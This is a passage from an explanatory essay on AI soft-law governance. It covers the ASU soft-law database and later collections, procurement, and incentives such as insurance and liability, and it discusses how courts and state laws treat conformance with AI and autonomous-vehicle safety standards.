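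The database's most serious limitation now is that it stops at 2019. In *Procurement in AI Soft Law Governance Programs*, Gutierrez and Marchant call it a "snapshot" of 2001–2019. Gutierrez said in July 2021 that he would not be surprised if organizations had already created 200 more programs. The database ends almost three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it contains none of the commitments companies have since made about frontier models. Its percentages describe soft law for an earlier generation of AI, and there is no good reason to assume they still hold.

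### Earlier and later collections

Earlier inventories were smaller and mostly covered ethical principles. Jobin and colleagues analyzed about 80 documents in 2019, and a team at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center compared 36. AlgorithmWatch listed 167 guidelines, about as many as the 158 principles on ASU's list. The ASU team therefore mainly added the other 476 programs, which earlier researchers had largely left out because they were strategies, standards, codes or certification schemes.

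Georgetown and Purdue researchers launched the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA) in July 2024. Unlike the ASU database, it collects laws and regulations as well as standards and other soft law, and its team keeps adding to it. In *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, Arnold, Schiff and colleagues complained that earlier collections tended not to explain how they chose documents, and that many seemed to be maintained inconsistently. The complaint about method applies less to the ASU database, because its team published its criteria and a codebook, but its coverage still ends in 2019.

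AGORA's annotators decide which of 77 codes apply to each document, and a second person reviews every decision. To test the method, two pairs of annotators each coded the same 21 documents. On one measure, where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.83 overall, but individual codes ranged from 0.43 to 1. Trained readers can therefore disagree about what a governance document covers, even with detailed instructions. The ASU themes also required people to interpret text, so the same caution applies to them.

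AGORA is strongest on American law, so it can't simply replace the ASU database. It aims to include all federal AI laws and regulations proposed or enacted since 2020, but its team collects state and foreign documents less systematically. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* lists major corporate commitments among AGORA's next priorities. AGORA had reached version 1.24.0 by January 2026, according to the Observatory's *AGORA Dataset* (2026), and a newer version has since appeared.

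Marchant later did similar work with Benjamin Faveri, a researcher at CEIMIA, an AI center in Montreal. In 2024 they published a dataset of more than 1,400 AI standards from ISO, the IEEE, the European telecommunications institute ETSI and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. They also compiled more than 200 US state and federal measures on AI, so their work covered hard law as well as soft law.

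The increase from 60 standards in the ASU database to 1,400 in the newer dataset does not measure five years of growth, because the newer dataset also covers technical standards and standards merely related to AI. The ASU database required a program to address AI's governance or management. Totals vary widely even among recent collections. ITU's *AI Standards Exchange Database* lists more than 870 standards and related publications, including some still in development.

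*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites both the 1,400 standards and the ASU programs as evidence that AI has too many overlapping rules. Companies don't know which ones to follow, and each new standard can bring another audit. Marchant, who sat on the project's advisory group, had described a similar problem when he proposed a coordinating committee. Faveri and colleagues are more skeptical of central coordination and suggest that a loose network of institutions may suit AI better than a hierarchy, provided their rules work together across borders.

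### Procurement and Gutierrez's later work

The team wanted the database to serve as a reference library. An organization writing a policy on autonomous weapons, for instance, could look up what others had written and borrow from it. Eliot (2021), in *An amazing treasure trove of soft law about AI*, recommended it to lawyers as a reference library, and Tech Monitor used its dates to show how recent the boom in soft law was. Neither shows that anyone wrote a better program because of the database.

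Gutierrez gave a fuller example of the database's use in *Procurement as an AI Governance Change Agent* (The Regulatory Review, 2022). He searched the 634 programs for the word "procurement", found it in 44 of them, and compiled 86 relevant statements. Procurement matters for soft law because a government that buys AI can make voluntary expectations a condition of the sale.

Governments, alone or with other organizations, wrote 88% of the statements. Most were instructions to themselves: 72% of the statements were internal, 22% addressed outsiders, and 6% addressed both. Gutierrez also sorted them by purpose, allowing up to two purposes for each:

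- **Better purchasing** (66%). Guidelines from the British government and the World Economic Forum told agencies to keep testing an AI tool throughout its life and to avoid dependence on a single vendor.
- **More soft law** (30%). A New York City task force on automated decisions called for a set of best practices that agencies could consult.
- **Protection of rights** (27%). UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, recommended using public purchasing to promote gender equality in AI.
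- **Faster technological development** (17%). Several trade associations wanted governments to fund AI by buying it.

Only 7% of the programs mentioned procurement, though a search for that one word would miss documents that used only terms like "purchasing" or "tenders". The figure is still strikingly low, given how many of the programs came from governments. Most of these governments apparently issued advice on AI without mentioning procurement, one of the few ways they could make suppliers follow it.

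Gutierrez, who cataloged voluntary rules at ASU, had come there with a doctorate in policy analysis from the Pardee RAND Graduate School. By the time the procurement article appeared in July 2022, he was an AI policy researcher at the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that had organized the Asilomar conference. He also co-wrote a proposal for how the EU's AI Act, a binding law, should define general-purpose AI systems. The proposal defined them as systems that can perform or adapt to a range of distinct tasks, including some their developers did not specifically train them for.

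## Enforcing voluntary rules through incentives and liability

Only about 30% of the 634 programs in the ASU database publicly mention any means of enforcement or implementation, according to the Brookings post that launched the database. This share is a rough guide to what organizations do, because one company may train its staff in its AI principles without saying so publicly, while another may announce an ethics committee that never meets.

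Marchant and Gutierrez classified the mechanisms by whether the resources come from inside the organization or from independent outsiders. They also separated *levers*, which are actions an organization can take, from *roles*, which are people or groups responsible for taking them. *Soft law 2.0* gives examples of each combination:

| | Internal | External |
|---|---|---|
| **Lever** | Training employees | Having a third party verify compliance |
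| **Role** | A "champion" who promotes the issue within the company | An outside committee that advises on or supervises the program |

Most of the mechanisms on their full list are internal, so the organization that made a promise often controls its enforcement too, and can cut the budget when the promise becomes expensive. In *Transitioning From Ideas to Action*, Gutierrez (2021) therefore treats incentives as the first step, reasoning that an organization will build mechanisms once convinced that enforcement serves its own interests. He and Marchant use the name *Soft Law 2.0* for soft law that has both incentives and mechanisms from the start.

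### The Soft Law 2.0 toolbox

Most incentives in the toolbox are forms of indirect enforcement, in which someone other than the rule's author controls something the company wants.

Academic journals and funders have this kind of power over researchers. Leading journals enforce the stem cell guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR). ISSCR (2025) addressed its latest update to researchers, journal editors and funders. Funders can also make compliance a condition of a grant, but that matters little to an AI company that pays for its own research.

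Insurers can enforce voluntary rules by refusing coverage or charging more for it. In *AI Insurance*, Tournas and Bowman (2021) noted that insurance did not appear in the ASU database, although they think insurers could become "quasi-regulators" of AI. Its absence may be partly because the database collects published programs, while insurers set their expectations more in private contracts.

Their precedent is nanotechnology. Munich Re, a company that insures other insurers, published a report on the technology's risks in 2002, and Swiss Re and Lloyd's followed. In 2010 Lexington Insurance introduced a policy specifically for makers of nanomaterials, which it has apparently since withdrawn. By 2021 nobody had publicly reported a significant claim for harm to human health. The example shows that insurers study a new technology early, but provides little evidence of whether they change how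 companies behave. Insurers mostly used their existing policies with small adjustments, and without claims they had little basis for charging a careless company more than a careful one.

Certification works through customers, who usually can't inspect an AI system themselves. A company without a certificate may lose sales to a certified competitor if customers value what the certificate measures.

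Companies may also adopt soft law to avoid inflexible legislation. Marchant and Gutierrez give the example of video game publishers, who created their rating system to keep the government from regulating them. The threat of legislation is weaker for AI companies in the United States while the federal government is discouraging states from regulating them.

Under liability law, an injured person can sue and a court can order the company to pay, without an insurer, a customer or a legislature acting first. Marchant has worked on liability longer than on any other incentive, mostly using self-driving vehicles as his example.

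### Self-driving vehicles and the standards nobody has promised to follow

In 2012 Marchant and Rachel Lindor argued in "The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System" that autonomous vehicles could make roads safer and still ruin their manufacturers. A human driver who causes a crash usually pays for it, but when software is driving, the manufacturer is sued instead. Manufacturers could therefore face more claims even if the total number of crashes fell.

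In a 2020 article on the same subject, Marchant and Rida Bazzi predicted that jurors would be harsh because people fear exotic technologies out of proportion to the danger, and because they are especially unforgiving when a product sold as a safety improvement hurts someone, which psychologists call *betrayal aversion*. But injured people would also have difficulty, because proving that complex software was defective is expensive, particularly when another vehicle started the crash.

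A federal safety standard could have given both sides a benchmark for the vehicle. *Swords and Shields* (Marchant, 2025) explains why the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had not written one. The agency thought a standard would be premature and might give the public false confidence or hold back the technology. Companies also worried that NHTSA would be slow to update it, an example of the pacing problem.

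His third reason is that federal vehicle standards must use objective tests that anyone can repeat, and a manufacturer can design its software to pass a test it knows in advance. The danger lies mainly in unusual situations that are new to the software. A faster agency would still have this problem, which makes the case for a different kind of standard stronger than it would be based on the pacing problem alone.

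UL 4600, which the safety organization Underwriters Laboratories published in April 2020, requires a written *safety case* with three parts: claims about the hazards a vehicle will avoid, an argument for why it will avoid them, and evidence such as test results. The standard does not prescribe a particular engineering method, but it includes criteria for independent assessors. UL issued a revised version in March 2022.

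Marchant counts five major private standards for these vehicles and considers them complementary. Experts from the manufacturers helped write them, but he found that no manufacturer had publicly committed to following any of them. He attributes this to safety standards costing companies money and adding to their legal responsibility, unlike compatibility standards, which companies gain from adopting. He proposes that courts reward companies that conform.

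### One crash, with and without conformance

Suppose a driverless taxi reaches a construction site where a worker is waving traffic into the opposite lane. The software misreads the gesture and the car hits him. He sues for negligence and a design defect, and asks for punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish reckless or malicious conduct.

First, suppose the manufacturer followed UL 4600. Its safety case listed workers directing traffic as a hazard, explained how the car would recognize them, and included test results.

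- **Negligence.** The jury has to decide whether the company took reasonable care. The company can present the standard and its safety case as evidence that it did. The worker's lawyer can reply that the standard was out of date or too lenient, and the jury may agree.
- **Design defect.** In some states the jury asks whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented or lessened the injury. In others it asks whether the car was as safe as consumers would expect. Conformance helps the company in most states, though perhaps less than it does on negligence. Because UL 4600 doesn't prescribe a design, following it can't show that no better sensor was available.
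- **Punitive damages.** Conformance helps most here, because a company that followed a serious safety standard does not look reckless. A federal appeals court has said that compliance with industry standards "serves to negate conscious disregard". The protection can still fail if the company knew of a remaining danger and neither fixed it nor warned anyone, or rejected a safer design purely to save money.

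The safety case could therefore also hurt the company. If the company put the car on the road after its own tests showed that the car often misread hand signals, the worker's lawyer would have written evidence of those results.

If the manufacturer ignored UL 4600 and prepared no safety case, the worker can use this as evidence of negligence and of a defect, but it does not automatically prove either. The company can try to show that its own methods were just as good. To seek punitive damages, his lawyer can tell the jury that the company cut corners even though experts had published a way to make these cars safer. Some courts have allowed punitive damages partly because a company ignored industry standards.

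Pennsylvania is the exception. In *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023), its Supreme Court held that a manufacturer can't use compliance with industry standards to defend itself against a strict liability claim for defective design. The court reasoned that strict liability concerns the product, while compliance shows only how the manufacturer behaved. The conforming company could still use its safety case to defend against the negligence claim, and a lower Pennsylvania court has allowed such evidence on punitive damages.

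Marchant calls conformance a partial "shield" and nonconformance a partial "sword", and the cases he cites support both. But courts give less weight to a standard that lacks industry-wide recognition, and no manufacturer has publicly adopted these standards. Marchant's sketch of a plaintiff's argument also includes the claim that other manufacturers have conformed, which a lawyer can't make if none has said so. Both effects would therefore be weakest for the first companies to decide whether to conform, when an incentive is most needed.

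A company may also prefer to follow a standard without announcing it. If it publicly commits to the standard and then falls short, a plaintiff can accuse it of misleading the public as well as making an unsafe product. Following the standard quietly would avoid that risk and keep much of the protection from liability, but regulators and customers would not know the company was following it.

### How courts have treated standards

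Hurwitz and Lu (2026) test these claims more broadly in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*. They collected 107 court decisions that discussed industry standards in a relevant way and concluded, "Compliance is almost never conclusive; noncompliance is rarely sufficient by itself."

This agrees with Marchant's description of the law, including his point about punitive damages. They found that courts generally reject such damages when the defendant complied. They say their sample is not comprehensive, and it contains only reported decisions. They used ChatGPT to look for patterns in the cases and write a first draft of the analysis, which Hurwitz then revised. Their main finding is still credible because it matches the older cases that Marchant cites.

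Hurwitz and Lu are less hopeful about AI. Courts trust a standard partly because it reflects what engineers have learned from years of accidents, and AI standards were written before most of that experience existed. They therefore expect judges to use AI standards mainly as evidence, for example to decide whether an expert witness used a sound method or whether a precaution was feasible. They doubt that courts will soon accept these standards as a safe harbor (a guarantee against liability).

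AI systems also change after release. A plaintiff may use a new standard to show that a precaution was possible earlier, and the company will answer that nobody expected that precaution at the time. Courts have handled this dispute with ordinary machines, but it will come up far more often with software that developers update every few weeks.

Settlements may slow the courts down further, because a settlement can change what a company does but leaves no ruling for later courts to follow. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind a chatbot after her son's death, and in May 2025 a federal judge let the main claims go ahead. By January 2026 the parties had reportedly agreed to settle.

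### The proposal for state liability shields

Legislatures can give a standard more weight than judges would. In the law review article *Private Standards as Liability Shields*, Marchant and Jordan Buckwald propose that states shield AI systems that conform to "recognized comprehensive risk management standards" from liability. They say states face a dilemma because the federal government is not regulating AI but threatens states that do with preemption (overriding their laws) and the loss of funding. They add that different rules in each state could slow innovation. They discuss drawbacks of the shield but conclude that it is a simple step that would promote innovation and protect citizens.

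Two obvious candidates for this kind of enforcement are the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organization. Marchant chairs the IEEE working group on a third, P2863, a recommended practice for how organizations govern AI, as he disclosed in *Swords and Shields*. The role gives him practical knowledge of how standards are made and a stake in their success.

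It may be unclear what conforming to the NIST framework means. *AI Malpractice* (2024) quotes the law professor Bryan Choi, who wrote that much about the framework "remains underdetermined" and that it is not a checklist. A company could claim to follow it after doing very little, and it would be hard to prove otherwise to a jury. ISO/IEC 42001 is better in this respect because an auditor can certify compliance. But the certificate covers the company's management, and a well-managed company can still sell a dangerous product. Hurwitz and Lu give the example of a chatbot for young people whose developer's process for governing risk overlooked self-harm.

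The strength of the liability shield would matter as much as the choice of standard. In Texas, a carmaker that meets federal safety standards is presumed not liable, but a plaintiff can overcome this by showing that a standard was inadequate to protect the public. A Michigan law went much further for prescription drugs, making federal approval almost a complete defense. Both laws rewarded compliance with a government's decision, whereas a strong shield for following a private standard would require the public to place the same trust in a body that voters don't control.

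### State laws that already use voluntary standards

Several states have written voluntary standards into AI laws. Fryc, in *Incentives or Obligations?*, a comparison for the Future of Privacy Forum, describes five:

| State | How the law uses outside standards |
|---|---|
| Texas | Gives companies a defense if they comply with the NIST framework or a similar one |
| California | Requires frontier developers to disclose whether and how far they use recognized standards |
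| New York | Requires developers to disclose how they handle such standards |
| Montana | Requires users of AI in critical infrastructure to have a risk management framework that considers them |
| Colorado (original act) | Required organizations using AI to adopt a risk program in line with a recognized framework, and offered a defense for following one |

Texas comes closest to offering a shield, but its defense applies when the state attorney general enforces the act and would not stop an injured person from suing. Colorado's defense was also against the attorney general, and by March 2026 a state working group had proposed a revision that dropped the references to outside standards. California and New York rely on publicity instead, so a company can follow a weak standard as long as it says so.

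Bills pending in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont in early 2026 were closer to what Marchant and Buckwald want. They would protect AI developers from product liability suits if they test and audit their systems according to industry best practices. A developer would also have to give the attorney general information about its training data, the risks it foresaw, and the results of *red-teaming*, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. These duties would partly solve the problem of proof, because the state would have a record from before anyone was hurt.

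Fryc is more confident than Hurwitz and Lu about what companies gain without such laws, and suggests that following NIST or ISO standards could decide most strict liability cases involving AI. The 107 decisions don't support that. Companies would also have less need for a statutory shield if the courts already protected them that much.

### Who writes the standards

Every version of the liability shield depends on the quality of the standards behind it, and industry experts hold most of the seats on the committees that write them. The plaintiffs' lawyer Harry Philo complained in 1965 that safety codes were "a compromise between the safe and unsafe practice". Hadfield and Clark's objection about democratic accountability applies even more strongly here, because a shield would let a private committee's choices limit what an injured person can recover.

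Marchant answers that the committees are open to academics, advocacy groups and officials, and generally work by consensus. If a standard still favors industry, the plaintiff's lawyer can tell the jury so. But a Wisconsin court upheld the exclusion of a ladder standard from evidence partly because the committee included people from outside the industry, so the standard did not show what the industry customarily did. Marchant calls that decision "wrong-headed", and he is right that it penalizes committees for the balance that makes their standards more trustworthy.

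Ronen Avraham, a legal scholar who reviewed *Swords and Shields* for Jotwell in February 2026, thinks the partial shield suits existing institutions. He had earlier proposed complete protection for doctors who follow approved medical guidelines, but his plan would have made the organizations that wrote the guidelines liable for any that were too dangerous. Organizations that write vehicle standards face no such liability, so Avraham warns against giving large manufacturers full immunity for following rules they helped write. He also thinks Marchant says too little about how to supervise standard-setters once courts rely on them.

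In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, policy analyst Dean Ball (2025) proposed that private bodies, authorized and overseen by government, certify AI developers that choose to take part. Certification would protect developers from liability when customers misuse their models. A state-level version, in Hyperdimensional's *Putting Private Governance into Action*, extends the protection to all tort liability in the state, which covers nearly every claim for accidental injury. The certifiers would have to show that they were independent of industry and would audit each developer about once a year. The Dispatch described California's SB 813 as the first major bill to take up the idea.

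Ball's plan addresses two weaknesses in Marchant's, because an auditor would verify conformance and the state could choose who sets the standards. But it would leave people injured by a certified system worse off, because full immunity would stop a jury from deciding that a standard was too weak and ordering compensation, as it still can under Marchant's partial shield. A mistake by the certifier would then go uncorrected until the state noticed it.

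Both proposals also assume that companies must earn protection. The Trump administration's national AI framework would stop states from penalizing developers for "a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models", according to Lowenstein's *The Trump AI National Policy Framework* (2026). The firm thinks developers might still be liable for faults in the model itself. But if Congress adopted the framework, developers would receive much of the protection in Ball's original proposal without being certified, so they would have less reason to follow a voluntary standard.
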